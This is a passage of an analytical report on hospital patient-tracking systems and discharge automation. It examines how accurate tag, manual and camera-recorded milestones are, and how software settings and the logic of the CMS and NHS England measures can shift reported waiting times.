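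Kontakt.io gives an example with times in *Improve Bed Availability and Reduce Unnecessary Days*. A doctor signs the discharge order at 10:00, the patient leaves the hospital at 12:00, and the nurse finishes the paperwork at 14:00. Any of these could reasonably be called the discharge time. Without automation, the health record uses 14:00. Kontakt.io's Rapid Room Turnover instead acts at 12:00, under a rule much like the one in TeleTracking's patent:

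- If a patient has a discharge order, and the patient's tag shows that she has left the hospital, then ask the cleaners to prepare the room.

The company's *The ROI on Discharge Automation* (2024) defines discharge automation as creating the discharge event in Epic, a widely used electronic health record, when the patient is leaving rather than when a nurse enters it. It puts the average lag between departure and entry at about 90 minutes. It also notes that nurses sometimes log several discharges at once, so cleaners receive a batch of requests when they can keep up with only one or two. The discharge times that nurses enter may therefore reflect when they reached a computer more than when patients left.

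These figures come from companies selling a remedy, but a correctly detected departure does give a better time for leaving the building than paperwork finished two hours later. Using it also changes what the recorded discharge time means. Suppose the cleaners finish the room in Kontakt.io's example at 14:40. If discharge is recorded when the paperwork is finished, at 14:00, the room took 40 minutes to turn over. If it is recorded when the patient left, at 12:00, the same room took two hours and 40 minutes, and the patient's stay was two hours shorter. A hospital that switches from paperwork times to detected departures could therefore report shorter stays and slower room turnover without anyone working differently.

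The word "leaves" is also ambiguous. *The ROI on Discharge Automation* describes the trigger in some places as the patient leaving her room and in others as her leaving the facility. *How it works* (2025), a shorter page about the same product, describes the cleaners getting an alert after the patient has been discharged and has left the building. These would be different rules. A patient with a discharge order who goes for a last X-ray has left her room but not the facility, and she will return to the room.

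Some hospitals record departure and discharge separately. In Niagara Health's *Using the Discharge Gadget*, a set of instructions for staff at a Canadian hospital group, the status changes to "Patient Departed" when the transport job is complete. The bed becomes "Dirty" only after staff complete the discharge in the registration system, even if the patient has already left. A reader can therefore distinguish the time the patient left from the time staff completed the discharge.

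### How the location system and the health record divide the work

Either the location system or the health record can apply a business rule, and many hospitals use both. Epic's *Operations* lists 11 companies whose location systems connect to its health record. According to the page, the connection can, for example, document when a patient is wheeled into and out of an operating room.

*Reducing Clicks + Increasing Clarity* (Midmark, 2025) describes how Midmark's CareFlow software and Epic divide the work in one such connection. When a patient arrives, staff type the badge number into Epic, which sends the patient's details to CareFlow. CareFlow sends Epic the patient's location each time it changes. Epic's modules for emergency care, surgery and bed management use these updates to fill in times and statuses. For instance, if a patient moves from intensive care to a general ward, the bed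 assignment changes automatically and cleaners receive a notice about the old room.

Foucht (2025), in *From Crisis to Comfort*, follows an invented patient called Alex through the same system. When Alex reaches an exam room, his presence there is enough to mark him as admitted to the emergency department. When a doctor wearing a badge walks in, Epic adds her to his treatment team and marks the exam as in process. The next milestone follows from this rule:

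- If the doctor's badge leaves the exam room, and the exam is in process, then mark the exam as complete.

Alex then needs surgery. Epic uses his location to record when he enters and leaves the preparation area and the operating room, and when he reaches the recovery area. Most of these milestones are about location, so a system that identifies rooms correctly can support them directly. The display for his family shows "In Procedure", which implies that the procedure has started, although a patient can lie in an operating room for some time while the anaesthetist works or the team waits for an instrument.

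Kontakt.io's connection to Epic works in a similar way. Epic links surgical events to types of unit, such as preparation, operating room and recovery, and records each event when the patient's tag reaches a unit of the linked type. These events can include the start and end of anaesthesia, although a change of room can only approximate those times. In the emergency department, Epic can add a clinician to the treatment team when the clinician and patient are in the same place.

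Hospitals can also add custom rules for unusual movements. For example, a patient who starts bleeding in the recovery area may have to go straight back to the operating room. A simple rule might record this as a second operation or overwrite the original arrival time. A custom rule could keep both arrivals under one case. Anyone comparing operating times between hospitals would need to know how each one records returns.

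### What a location message contains

If the location system applies one rule before Epic applies another, the information available in Epic about the earlier rule depends on the message between the two systems. Health Level Seven (HL7), which writes standards for exchanging health data, is drafting a common format for these messages using FHIR, its current framework for such exchanges. The draft, HL7's *Real Time Location Services Implementation Guide* (2025), had its first ballot version in March 2023 and its second in August 2025.

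The draft would give location systems a current standard. HL7 explains that the only earlier one was part of HL7 version 3, and that the American National Standards Institute withdrew it in 2022. Products can stay in use after a standard is withdrawn, however. Midmark's *CareFlow™ EMR Interface to Epic* describes a connection based on version 3 that a hospital first used in 2012.

In the draft's main workflow, the health record alone knows which patient is wearing which tag:

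1. Staff enter the tag's number in the patient's record.
2. The health record asks the RTLS to send updates about that tag.
3. The RTLS sends a message each time it decides that the tag has a new location.
4. The health record looks up whose tag it is and saves the location as the patient's.
5. At discharge, staff record that the patient has returned the tag, and the health record asks the RTLS to stop.

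This gives the RTLS a smaller role than it has in Midmark's arrangement, where CareFlow also receives patient data. A location system that has only tag numbers can't check for a discharge order, so the health record or some other software has to apply any rule that needs one. HL7 plans a later version that covers systems with patient information.

The draft includes a sample location message with tag number 12345678, the status "active", the location "Example Medical Center - Room 317", and a time on 24 March 2023. HL7 gives the time to a ten-millionth of a second, but this doesn't show how precisely anyone knows when the tag entered the room. In FHIR, the timestamp at this level of a message records when the software assembled the message, and the sample has no separate field for the tag's arrival. If the location system had waited two minutes to make sure the tag was staying, a reader couldn't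 tell from the message.

HL7 also lists no message component for the version of the rules, the dwell threshold or the system's confidence that it has chosen the right room. The draft places what counts as an updated location outside its scope and leaves it "to the implementing RTLS to define".

A vendor could still add this information. The record that describes a tag must contain an identifier and may contain a location. FHIR also allows optional extensions and fields for software versions and configuration settings. HL7 includes an optional field for "a set of rules under which this content was created", but in FHIR that field is meant for special rules that a receiving system must know to interpret the data. The version and configuration fields describe the tag, while the business rules and time thresholds usually run on a server. The sample message uses none of these options, and the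 guide gives vendors no common way to report their rules.

A planned addition to the guide would extend this dependence to encounters. The RTLS would notify the health record when two tags were "co-located", for example when a patient and a clinician had been in the same place for more than 30 seconds. Under HL7's plan, the RTLS defines the minimum time. A health record could then mark an exam as started based on a threshold in another company's software.

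Someone who later reads the health record could see that a patient was in room 317 at 10:24, but not how long the software waited before recording this or how certain the location was. To find out, they would need the location system's settings from that day.

### When presence is a poor substitute for the event

Even if every tag is located correctly, a milestone can be false because the rule behind it makes a wrong assumption. The table lists some common rules from the Midmark and TeleTracking documents, each with a hypothetical but ordinary case in which it fails.

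| What the sensors detect | What the software records | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's badge leaves the exam room | Exam complete | The doctor has gone to fetch an ultrasound machine |
| The cleaning cart leaves the room | Bed ready | The cleaner has gone to deal with an urgent spill next door |
| The patient's badge is in the drop box | Patient discharged | The patient is still in her room, waiting for a lift home |
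| The patient's tag is at an exit, and she has a discharge order | Patient discharged | She has gone down to the hospital pharmacy and will come back for her bag |
| The patient's tag is at her assigned bed | Bed occupied | She is on a trolley beside the bed while a nurse looks for clean sheets |

An exam can involve several visits. A doctor may take a history, leave to phone a specialist, and return 15 minutes later to finish. If the software treats the first departure as the end of the exam, the recorded exam is too short. If it waits for a possible return, the live screen will show some exams as unfinished after they have ended. The software can also record the start of an exam when none has begun, because a doctor who steps in to look for a colleague enters the room just as one who comes to examine the patient does.

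Foucht argues that this kind of automation gives executives reliable waiting times, "free from human error". It does remove the error of a busy doctor updating the record late, although even a late manual entry comes from someone who knows whether the exam is over. It also introduces a different error, in which the doctor's movements trigger an entry she didn't intend and may not notice.

The cart rule is weaker because it depends only on the cart, not on the cleaner or the bed. In Foucht's account, the bed becomes "cleaning" when a tagged cart enters the room and "ready" when it leaves. If a cleaner moves the cart out of the room to make way for a stretcher, the bed becomes "ready" even if the cleaning isn't finished. If a cleaner leaves the cart in the corridor and carries the supplies in, the bed never becomes "ready", even once it is clean. In TeleTracking's patent, the bed becomes available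 after the system determines that it has been serviced, but the patent does not tie that decision to a cart.

Hospital software can also expose such conflicts. SUNY Downstate's *QRG*, a quick-reference guide to bed turnover at a New York hospital, lists a separate tile colour for beds where somebody opened and completed a cleaning request while the patient was still recorded as being in the bed. Someone may have closed the cleaning job by mistake, or the patient may have left without anyone recording it. The colour doesn't show which happened, but it gives a supervisor a reason to check, which marking the bed "ready" would not.

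The main problem with the drop box is that the badge may not be dropped when the patient leaves. A nurse may collect it while going through the discharge papers, because she will be busy later, and the patient may then wait in her room for two hours until her daughter arrives. A patient may also go home with the badge still on. What a drop means also depends on where the box is. RFID Journal's *RFID Automates Hospital Discharge, Bed Management* describes a similar product whose reader can stand at the front desk of either a unit or the whole hospital. At the unit's desk, a dropped wristband might mean only that the patient has left the unit.

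Requiring a discharge order would prevent some of these mistakes, such as the software discharging a patient whose badge a nurse accidentally dropped in the box during a transfer. It would not help with the patient waiting for her daughter, because she already has an order. Adding a second condition improves a rule only when that condition differs between true and false cases.

An early badge drop affects more than the discharge time. In Foucht's example, the drop discharges the patient in Epic, changes the bed to "dirty" and summons the cleaners, without anyone touching the health record. A cleaner who finds the patient still in her chair will probably come back later, so the room won't be turned over too soon. But the recorded discharge time will still be two hours early unless somebody corrects it.

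## How accurate are the milestones that these rules produce?

A badge dropped two hours early makes one discharge time wrong. To measure how common such errors are, researchers have an observer in a department write down when each event happens, then compare those notes with the hospital's records. The records may miss an event, put the person in the wrong room, or give the wrong time. Many published accuracy figures cover only one of these failures, so a system's times can match the observer's to within seconds even though the system missed a quarter of the events.

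### Times that staff enter by hand

Vendors offer automatic times as a replacement for manual ones, so manual entry is the natural baseline. *Accuracy of Staff-Initiated Emergency Department Tracking System Timestamps* (Gordon, Flottemesch and Asplin, 2008) tested both. An observer recorded 901 movements of patients and staff in an emergency department, at all hours of the day. The researchers could match 686 of them (76%) to times that staff had entered with a keyboard and mouse.

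The median entry was 1.8 minutes earlier than the observer's time, which seems good enough for most purposes. But a quarter of entries were at least 30.7 minutes early, and another quarter were at least 2.9 minutes late. Staff may have clicked some patients through to the next step when they decided to move them, before the patients had moved. A department's median can therefore be about right even when an individual patient's time is half an hour off. Gordon and colleagues advise hospitals to report medians for this reason.

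Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Operational data integrity during electronic health record implementation in the ED*, followed 260 patients through a suburban American emergency department, 122 in the four weeks before the hospital switched to Epic's health record and 138 in the four weeks after. Assistants timed each patient with stopwatches set to the US Naval Observatory's master clock. The table shows how often the electronic time differed from the observed one by more than ten minutes.

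| Recorded time | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Placed in a bed | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| First evaluation by a clinician | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Decision to admit or discharge | 29.3% | 16.1% |
| Exit from the department | 19.2% | 14.6% |

An error in either the start or end time can make an interval wrong. The time from first evaluation to decision was off by more than ten minutes in almost 40% of cases, both before and after the switch. The time from decision to exit, which for admitted patients corresponds to boarding, was off by more than ten minutes in 29.7% of cases before the switch and 21.6% after. A boarding time a few minutes under CMS's four-hour limit could easily be recorded as over it.

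These figures leave out some much larger errors caused by software rather than typing. For eight days after the switch, the record gave every discharged patient an exit time of 23:59. For 12 days, each admitted patient had identical arrival and bed placement times. A faulty database query also hid the records of 13% of the patients observed after the switch, and the hospital's public reports left out such patients too. Ward and colleagues found the identical times by checking the electronic data for implausible patterns, but they noticed the missing records only because they had observed those patients themselves.

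Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, counting a nurse's entry as wrong if it was off by more than 60 seconds. In the summer of 2023, observers spent ten weeks in the operating rooms of a children's hospital in Wisconsin and compared six events in each of 202 operations with the nurses' entries. Of the 1,217 entries, 17.0% were wrong. The error rate ranged from 10.0% for the first incision to 27.3% for the verification before the procedure, and was 33.9% in orthopaedics and 9.3% in gastroenterology.

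Accuracy depended most on how long the nurse waited before typing. When nurses recorded an event as it happened, 1.3% of the times were wrong. The error rate was 26.9% after a delay of one to ten minutes and 38.4% after more than 20 minutes. About half of the entries were late. The nurses knew that observers were in the room, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Bradley and colleagues recommend capturing events automatically, including with location tags, but they did not test any automatic method. Tags could take over the recording of two of their six events, the patient's entry to and exit from the operating room, but they cannot detect an incision. The nurses' error rates for entry and exit were 13.9% and 20.3%.

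### How close tag times come to the observer's

When a tag system does record an event, the recorded time is usually close to the actual time. Staff in Gordon and colleagues' study also wore sensor badges that recorded times automatically. The middle half of those times fell between 1.3 and 0.9 minutes early, a range of 24 seconds, compared with more than 33 minutes for the manual entries. A badge can't detect a movement before it happens, so most likely two clocks didn't match, or the observer and the system counted different moments as the event. A constant error like this is easy to correct once someone has measured it.

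The badge result is based on only 60 events, 6.7% of those the observer noted. Gordon and colleagues attribute the low number to difficulties in carrying out the study, so the badges didn't necessarily miss the other 93%, but the 60 may have been the easy cases.

In a later study with more data, *A comparison of commercial and custom-made electronic tracking systems* (2015), Vakili, Pandit and colleagues gave each of 112 patients at a Johns Hopkins eye clinic an infrared tag that worked automatically and a card to swipe before and after each room. An investigator also noted when the patients moved. The infrared times differed from the investigator's by a mean of 20.9 seconds and the card times by 12.9 seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. No company funded the work, and the researchers found only two earlier studies without industry sponsorship that had checked a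 commercial system against human measurements in a working healthcare setting.

One of those two was a 2006 operating-room study by Marjamaa and colleagues, with a sample of 93. Vakili and colleagues report that its infrared tracking produced documentation 69% more accurate than manual methods, but that 15% of the data were missing.

### Events that never reach the record

The eye clinic's infrared system had a bigger problem with missing events than with wrong times. It captured only 75.4% of the 252 events. The swipe cards captured 83.7%, even though they depended on patients remembering to use them.

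The front desk caused most of the missed events because it was tall enough to block the signal between patients' tags and the receiver. The system recorded just 50.9% of events there, compared with 94.4% everywhere else. Patients checked out at the front desk, so the system had no end time for about half of the visits and could not show how long they had lasted, even though its times for most of each visit were accurate.

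Vakili and colleagues identified the cause only after the study ended. They could not test a remedy, because the hospital had already arranged to move the equipment to another part of the site.

If a system loses one event in ten at random, the average stays about the same, but if it loses events mainly when the department is crowded, the average leaves out the worst hours. *Real-Time Person Identification in a Hospital Setting* (2020), a systematic review, describes tags interfering with each other in overcrowded rooms, which gives some reason to worry about the second case.

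### People in the wrong room

Some detections put a person in the wrong place. In the eye clinic, patients dropped their infrared tags in a return bin when they left. Six times, the system recorded a tag in the bin as being in an exam room some distance away, and the investigators never found out why. Six errors are few compared with 252 events, but each would have shown a patient who had left as being back in an exam room.

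Wrong rooms were far more common in the Michigan eye clinic, which used cheaper tags without batteries. *Designing and validating a low-cost real time locating system* (Newman-Casey, Musser and colleagues, 2020) compared the system's output with direct observation. The raw data gave the patient's correct location 65.0% of the time, and smoothing with a hidden Markov model raised this to 80.6%. For doctors and other providers, smoothing raised accuracy only from 77.9% to 79.1%.

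These rates matter more when a measure depends on locating two people, such as the time with a provider that Musser and colleagues later recorded in the same clinic. If errors in the two locations are independent, both locations are right only about 64% of the time (0.806 × 0.791). The errors may not be independent, because a spot with poor reception would affect both tags. The clinic's readers also detected nobody during some intervals, so the researchers had to leave out some participants.

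Such a system can still support a comparison of averages. Musser and colleagues used it to show that technicians spent 2.9 minutes less with each patient after the clinic changed its policy on eye tests. Random errors largely cancel out over more than 1,900 visits, and so do steady errors if they are the same before and after the change. But nobody could use the same data to determine how long a particular patient waited.

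A system that passes its installation tests can still be inaccurate in daily use. In Uganda, Choi and colleagues set a signal threshold for each room by carrying a beacon in and out, and kept it only when the system had correctly registered at least nine such trials. In daily use, however, most of the recorded paths did not match a normal route before cleaning. The researchers developed their cleaning rules only afterwards, so the live display clinicians used during the study did not include these corrections.

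The systematic review found similar variation among studies of battery-powered radio tags. The lowest rate of correct identification, 52.4%, came from a clinical setting. In one case, a reader could detect a tag on an identity card from 80 centimetres but a tag in a wristband from only 5. In another, putting two antennas in a room instead of one raised accuracy by 10%.

### Following a patient from start to finish

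Many performance figures depend on several correct detections in a row, so a system that detects single events well can still record many visits incompletely. If it detects each event 94.4% of the time, and the misses are independent, it will detect all five of a patient's milestones in only about 75% of visits.

At Karolinska, Moreira and colleagues needed a consistent route from arrival to the lifts near the scanning department. Of 281 patients with tags, the software found a possible stroke pathway for 242, or 86%. The researchers then excluded another 65, leaving 177 patients, or 63% of the original group. They gave these reasons for the exclusions, as a share of all 281 patients:

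- Too much of the route was missing, for example because a blanket covered the wristband (8.3%).
- The patient arrived while the location system was down (5.7%).
- The movements looked like those of a nurse carrying the tag (5.3%).
- The location data did not fit the nurses' handwritten log, for example because the tag stayed in one room all day (2.3%).

A more precise sensor would have solved few of these problems, because it would not have prevented system outages or put the tag on the patient's wrist sooner.

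The 63% also measures something different from the Michigan figures, because nobody observed and timed the stroke patients. The team checked the tag data against the nurses' log and the health record, and kept a case if the route had a recognised start and end. A case could be kept even if the recorded time of entry to the CT room was wrong. The excluded patients may also have differed from the others. For instance, if nurses used more blankets on the sickest patients, the published medians would describe the healthier ones.

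Philips Research provided the equipment and analysed the location data, and its staff helped design the study, write the paper and decide to publish it. If anything, this makes the 63% figure more believable, because a company that develops hospital technology has little reason to understate how well it works. Philips's involvement is more of a reason to be cautious about the paper's conclusion that the system could be used to time stroke care.

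### Comparisons with no observer

Other studies compare the tag with the health record and assume that the tag is right. *Characterization of emergency department abandonment using a real-time location system* (Geers and colleagues, 2020) looked at 1,181 patients who left a large emergency department in the American Midwest without being seen during 2016. In most emergency departments, staff discover a patient has gone only when they call a name and nobody answers. The study compared the departure time staff recorded with the last time a reader detected the patient's wristband.

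Staff recorded a later departure time than the wristbands did for all 1,181 patients, by a median of 70 minutes and a mean of 92. The median wait before leaving was 68 minutes according to the wristbands. Relying on the staff times would therefore make patients seem willing to wait about twice as long as they were.

Most of this gap is probably real, because a nurse who calls a name cannot know when the person walked out. But the wristbands had no batteries, and if a sleeve or a crowd blocked the final reads, the patient left later than the data suggest. The system recorded some other departures too late. Among patients in the second most urgent triage category, the wait had a mean of 182 minutes and a standard deviation of 634 minutes, which suggests that readers went on detecting a few wristbands long after those patients had stopped waiting, perhaps because they had left the wristbands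 behind.

At University Hospital Frankfurt, von Wagner, Queck, Beekers and colleagues calculated the length of stay of 1,149 emergency patients, first from the health record alone and then from the record and location data together. They report a "large gap" between the two results and conclude that location data can improve the quality of hospital times. Showing which result is closer to the truth takes a third source, such as an observer. The seven contributors declared no conflict of interest. Four of them work for Philips, including the manager of a product of this kind, and a fifth used to work there.

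### Cameras in operating rooms

The newest systems need no tags. Cameras film the operating room, and software recognises people, equipment and actions. This lets hospitals time events that do not involve a change of room, such as staff covering the patient with surgical drapes.

Apella, a San Francisco company that sells such a system, advertises it as "independently peer-reviewed", with F1 scores above 0.98 in an evaluation covering more than 100,000 operations. An F1 score combines the share of detections that are real events with the share of real events that the system detects, and a perfect score is 1.

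*Measuring provider-level differences in perioperative workflow using computer vision-based artificial intelligence* (Loo, Mcglennen and colleagues, 2025) is the source of this claim, though it mainly examines how much surgeons and nurses differ in speed, based on 2,502 knee replacements. One of its four authors, Nate Hilger, works for Apella, according to a separate study of the same system, *Implementation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Is Associated with Increased Case Volume* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The research was therefore not independent of the company, although the journal's review may have been.

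Nguyen and colleagues summarise the validation results as F1 scores of at least 0.97 for every event, with median time errors between 6.4 and 16.9 seconds. These times are much more accurate than nurses' delayed entries, and at least as accurate as those from the infrared tags at Johns Hopkins. On Apella's own grading scale, however, a system needs an F1 score of 0.98 for real-time decisions about individual operations, so 0.97 would fall one grade lower.

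A more serious question is how many events the cameras missed. Nguyen and colleagues write that experts annotated a random 10% sample of the events the system had detected. This sample can show how many detections were false and how far off their times were, but counting missed events requires somebody to watch whole recordings without relying on the system's list. Apella has also not disclosed how it divided its recordings between training and testing. If both sets included the same operating rooms, the scores may overstate how accurate the system would be in a hospital that installs it for the first time.

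Nguyen and colleagues' own study examined the number of operations performed in 15 operating rooms at Houston Methodist Hospital. An Apella employee did the original analysis, and a hospital analyst then repeated it. The hospital keeps video for at most 30 days, after which nobody can check a disputed time against it.

Other groups have reported similar accuracy on much smaller samples. In *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*, a camera system detected the draping in 95 of 96 videos, with a median time error of 19 seconds. The researchers had excluded 11 other videos because the drapes were transparent or because a lamp or robot arm blocked the view. A hospital can't leave out such operations, and if they count as misses, the detection rate falls from 99% to 89%. The standard deviation of the time error was 166 seconds, so a few of the detected times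 must have been several minutes off.

*Automated surgical workflow recognition in privacy-preserving depth videos of the operating room* describes a system that uses cameras to measure distance instead of recording ordinary pictures, so nobody can identify the people in the video. The system divided 21 keyhole operations into four phases and estimated the length of each with an average error of 35 to 44 seconds. An error of that size is small for an hour-long phase, but the shortest phase averaged only six minutes.

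### How far a result carries

Several of the tag studies are old. Hospitals could not buy Bluetooth Low Energy tags or camera systems like Apella's when Marjamaa's and Gordon's teams did their work. The Taiwanese study of mobile workstations found that ultra-wideband can now locate equipment to within about a third of a metre. That precision should mean fewer people are recorded in the wrong room, and a radio tag can work under a blanket that would block infrared. But if a nurse is carrying the patient's tag, a better sensor will only locate the nurse more exactly. Newer health record systems haven't solved the problem of manual entry either, since the Wisconsin nurses were using Epic in 2023.

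Accuracy can vary within a single building. Vakili and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers walked through a clinic as if they were patients. The infrared system's average error was two metres, it was especially unreliable in hallways, and the team had to recalibrate it four times in three months. At Johns Hopkins, placing one receiver differently might have made a poor system good.

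Software settings affect accuracy as much as the sensors do. In Michigan, the difference between 65.0% and 80.6% came entirely from software, since the tags, readers and reader locations were the same. Accuracy rates also depend on how each milestone is defined. When Ward and colleagues' hospital changed its health record, it also changed the "decision" time for admitted patients from the emergency doctor's decision to the moment when the admitting doctor completed the orders, so an accuracy rate for the old time does not apply to the new one.

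The observers in the Johns Hopkins and Michigan studies checked where people were, but they did not check the milestones that rules derived from those locations. To find the error rate of a milestone such as "exam complete", an observer would have to record when exams actually ended.

Gordon and colleagues advise each hospital to validate its own data before using them for anything high-profile. A published error rate applies to one site, with the sensors and settings it had during the test. If that hospital later moves a receiver, changes its tags or edits a dwell threshold, the rate may no longer hold.

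## How far can a change of settings move a recorded milestone?

The same change to a dwell threshold can add 12 minutes to one patient's recorded wait and leave another's unchanged. The effect depends on which setting changes and on what the patient did. The example below applies different settings to the same visit.

### One visit under different settings

An invented patient arrives at an emergency department at 10:00. At 10:41 a nurse seats him in a hallway chair. At 10:52 he steps into treatment room 12 for 40 seconds, then returns to the chair. At 11:04 he enters room 12 again and stays. Assume for now that the sensors always place him correctly, so every difference in this table comes from the settings.

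| Hallway chair counts as | Dwell threshold | Moment recorded | "In room" | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting area | 30 seconds | First read | 10:52 | 52 minutes |
| Waiting area | 120 seconds | First read | 11:04 | 64 minutes |
| Waiting area | 120 seconds | Threshold met | 11:06 | 66 minutes |
| Treatment space | 30 or 120 seconds | First read | 10:41 | 41 minutes |

CMS's limit for this wait is 60 minutes, so two of these rows meet it and two exceed it. Most people who had watched the visit would probably choose 64 minutes, since nobody can examine a patient in 40 seconds. But if a nurse gave him the room at 10:52 and then had to take it back for someone sicker, 52 minutes could be justified.

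The recorded end of the visit can shift in the same way. The sensors last detect his tag at 13:58, and the software has an exit timeout of five minutes. If the software records the last read as his departure, the visit took 3 hours 58 minutes. If it records the end of the timeout, the visit took 4 hours 3 minutes, which is over England's four-hour limit.

### What each setting moves

The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time. All the numbers are invented, so they illustrate how a setting can change a record, not how often that happens.

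| Setting | Change | Effect | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone label | Hallway chair becomes a treatment space | Shorter wait for a room | 64 to 41 minutes |
| Dwell threshold | Raised from 30 to 120 seconds | Longer wait, because a brief entry disappears | 52 to 64 minutes |
| Merge window | Cut from 30 to 5 seconds | Longer wait, if reads are patchy | 52 to 64 minutes |
| Stamping policy at entry | First read to threshold met | Longer wait, by the length of the threshold | 64 to 66 minutes |
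| Exit timeout | Raised from 0 to 5 minutes, recording the moment it runs out | Longer visit, by the length of the timeout | 3 h 58 min to 4 h 3 min |
| Exclusion rule | Drop visits with incomplete data | Share of visits over the limit moves either way | 20% to 17.9% |

The zone label has the largest effect because that effect depends on how long the patient stays in the zone, not on a setting measured in seconds. Relabelling the chair removes all the time the patient spent in it before he got a room, which was 23 minutes here and could be three hours on a bad night.

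Raising the dwell threshold moves the recorded milestone in jumps. For this patient, going from 30 seconds to 35 changes nothing, but going from 35 to 45 adds 12 minutes. Further increases have no effect until the threshold exceeds the length of his second stay in the room. Someone who tested a small change on a few visits could easily conclude, wrongly, that the setting hardly matters.

The merge window can change the recorded wait. Suppose that during the 40-second entry, the sensor in room 12 detects the tag for 15 seconds, loses it for 10 and detects it for another 15. If the software merges detections before applying a 30-second dwell threshold, a 30-second merge window joins them into one 40-second stay. That stay passes the threshold, so the recorded wait is 52 minutes. With a 5-second window, the detections remain two separate 15-second stays, so the software deletes both and records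 a wait of 64 minutes. The before-and-after comparison in Stanford's emergency department showed that the merge window doesn't always matter this much.

The stamping policy shifts every patient's recorded times by the same amount. If the software delays the start and end of an interval equally, as with entry to triage and entry to a treatment room, the delays cancel out. The delay remains when the interval starts with an arrival time typed by a clerk and ends with a time from a sensor.

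An exit timeout that is too short can also end the recorded visit early. If a blanket covers the wristband for six minutes and the timeout is five, the software may record that the patient has left while he is still in bed.

Exclusion rules can change the share of visits over a time limit without changing any patient's recorded time. Suppose 200 of a department's 1,000 visits are over the limit, and an analyst drops 50 visits because their data are incomplete. If 30 of those 50 were over the limit, the share falls from 20% to 17.9% (170 of 950). If only 10 were, it stays at 20%, and if fewer than 10 were, it rises. On crowded days, the visits with poor data may well also be the slow ones, which would lower the share.

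### What the American measure leaves open

CMS's new emergency care measure has time limits for the wait for a room, for boarding and for the whole stay. CMS adopted it in the outpatient payment rule for 2026, according to *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (American College of Cardiology, 2025). CMS finalised its next annual rule, for 2027, in November 2026, according to *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026). The details here come from the measure's specification for visits that end in 2027.

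The measure will replace two older ones that staff compile from patients' charts, the share of patients who leave without being seen and the median stay of those who go home (CMS). Small shifts will then matter more. If a department's software takes two minutes off every stay, the median falls by two minutes, which few people would notice, but the share of visits over a limit falls by the proportion that were up to two minutes over it.

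The specification has a written definition and a set of logical tests that run on the health record, and the two don't always match. The written definition requires the patient to reach a treatment room or a "dedicated treatment area that allows for audiovisual privacy" during the history and physical exam. An earlier draft, Yale CORE's *ECCQ Measure Specifications*, required only a "treatment space", which could more easily include a hallway chair. The privacy requirement seems to rule out most such chairs. However, the tests check only whether the location has a treatment code, which doesn't show whether there is a curtain. If a hospital gives the hallway chair that code, the computed wait is 41 minutes.

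The logic also uses the first treatment location in the record and sets no minimum time there, so the only filter is the dwell threshold in the hospital's own software. If the location system sends the 40-second entry to the health record, the wait is 52 minutes, and nothing later can change it. Extra false entries can therefore shorten a computed wait but never lengthen it.

A missing time also favours the hospital. If staff treat the patient in the hallway chair and send him home without moving him to a room, and the chair has no treatment code, the record contains no arrival in a treatment location. Without that time, the logic can't flag his wait as too long, so his visit stays in the total and passes the 60-minute test.

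The written definition counts waits "longer than 60 minutes", but the logic tests for 61 minutes or more, so a wait of 60 minutes and 40 seconds is too long by the definition but acceptable under the test.

To measure the total stay, CMS requires the time when the patient physically left the department. The logic uses the latest end time of any recorded period there, so if the software adds an exit timeout to departure times, the total stay and the boarding time would both be longer.

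The logic for arrival takes the latest start of a qualifying period in the department, which works if the record contains one unbroken period. Suppose the patient goes for a scan at 12:00 and returns at 12:20, and the hospital's software closes one period when he leaves and opens another when he returns. Read literally, the logic would put his arrival at 12:20 and shorten a visit of 3 hours 58 minutes to 1 hour 38 minutes. CMS presumably expects one period per visit. A hospital that gets its periods from tags would need a rule, similar to a merge window, that joins the periods before and after a scan.

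Boarding starts with the decision to admit, and four kinds of entry can mark it:

- an evaluation that ends in a decision to admit;
- an order to admit the patient;
- an order assigning a bed;
- the start of the inpatient admission.

The logic runs several tests on these entries, and a visit fails if any test measures 241 minutes or more before departure, so a hospital can't just choose the most convenient starting point. But each test uses the last matching entry, and one test accepts both inpatient admission orders and bed assignments. If a doctor orders an admission at 13:00, a coordinator assigns a bed at 16:00 and the patient leaves at 18:00, that test measures two hours of boarding instead of five. The visit still fails if the record also contains a separately coded decision to admit at 13:00. Two hospitals with the same delays could therefore report different results because their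 doctors use different order forms.

The measure's main exemption is for observation stays. Doctors place patients under observation to watch them for longer before deciding whether to admit or discharge them. CMS exempts these visits from the limits on boarding and total stay, but still counts them in the total number of visits, because health records cannot reliably distinguish observation in the emergency department from observation elsewhere in the hospital. The exemption applies however short the observation is, and even if a doctor later admits the patient. Suppose 200 of a department's 1,000 visits fail the measure, 20 of them only on boarding or total stay. If doctors place those 20 patients under observation, the failure rate falls from 20% to 18%.

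CMS compares each department with others of similar size, in bands of 20,000 visits a year. If every department in a band made the same edit, their relative scores would barely change. A department would gain an advantage by making the edit when its peers don't.

### What England's four-hour standard leaves open

In England, accident and emergency (A&E) departments should admit, transfer or discharge at least 95% of patients within four hours. The pledge appears in the Handbook to the NHS Constitution, according to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026). The health service last met the standard for a full year in 2013–14. In 2025–26 it met the four-hour limit for 74.9% of 28 million attendances, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026).

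The detailed rules are in NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2020), which NHS England still lists as its guidance. A visit exceeds the four-hour limit at 04:00:01. For ambulance patients, the clock starts at handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier, so a hospital can't delay the start beyond that by leaving patients in the vehicle. For other patients, it starts when reception or the triage clinician first records them, so any queue before that isn't measured.

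When the clock stops depends on how the visit ends.

| How the visit ends | When the clock stops |
|---|---|
| The patient goes home by his own means | When his clinical care is finished, even if he is still in the department |
| The patient goes home with hospital transport or social care support | When he leaves the department |
| The hospital admits the patient | When he leaves for a ward or operating theatre, or for a test on the way to one |
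| The patient walks out before treatment | When staff find that he has gone |
| The patient moves to a same-day care unit located inside A&E | When one consultant takes over from another |

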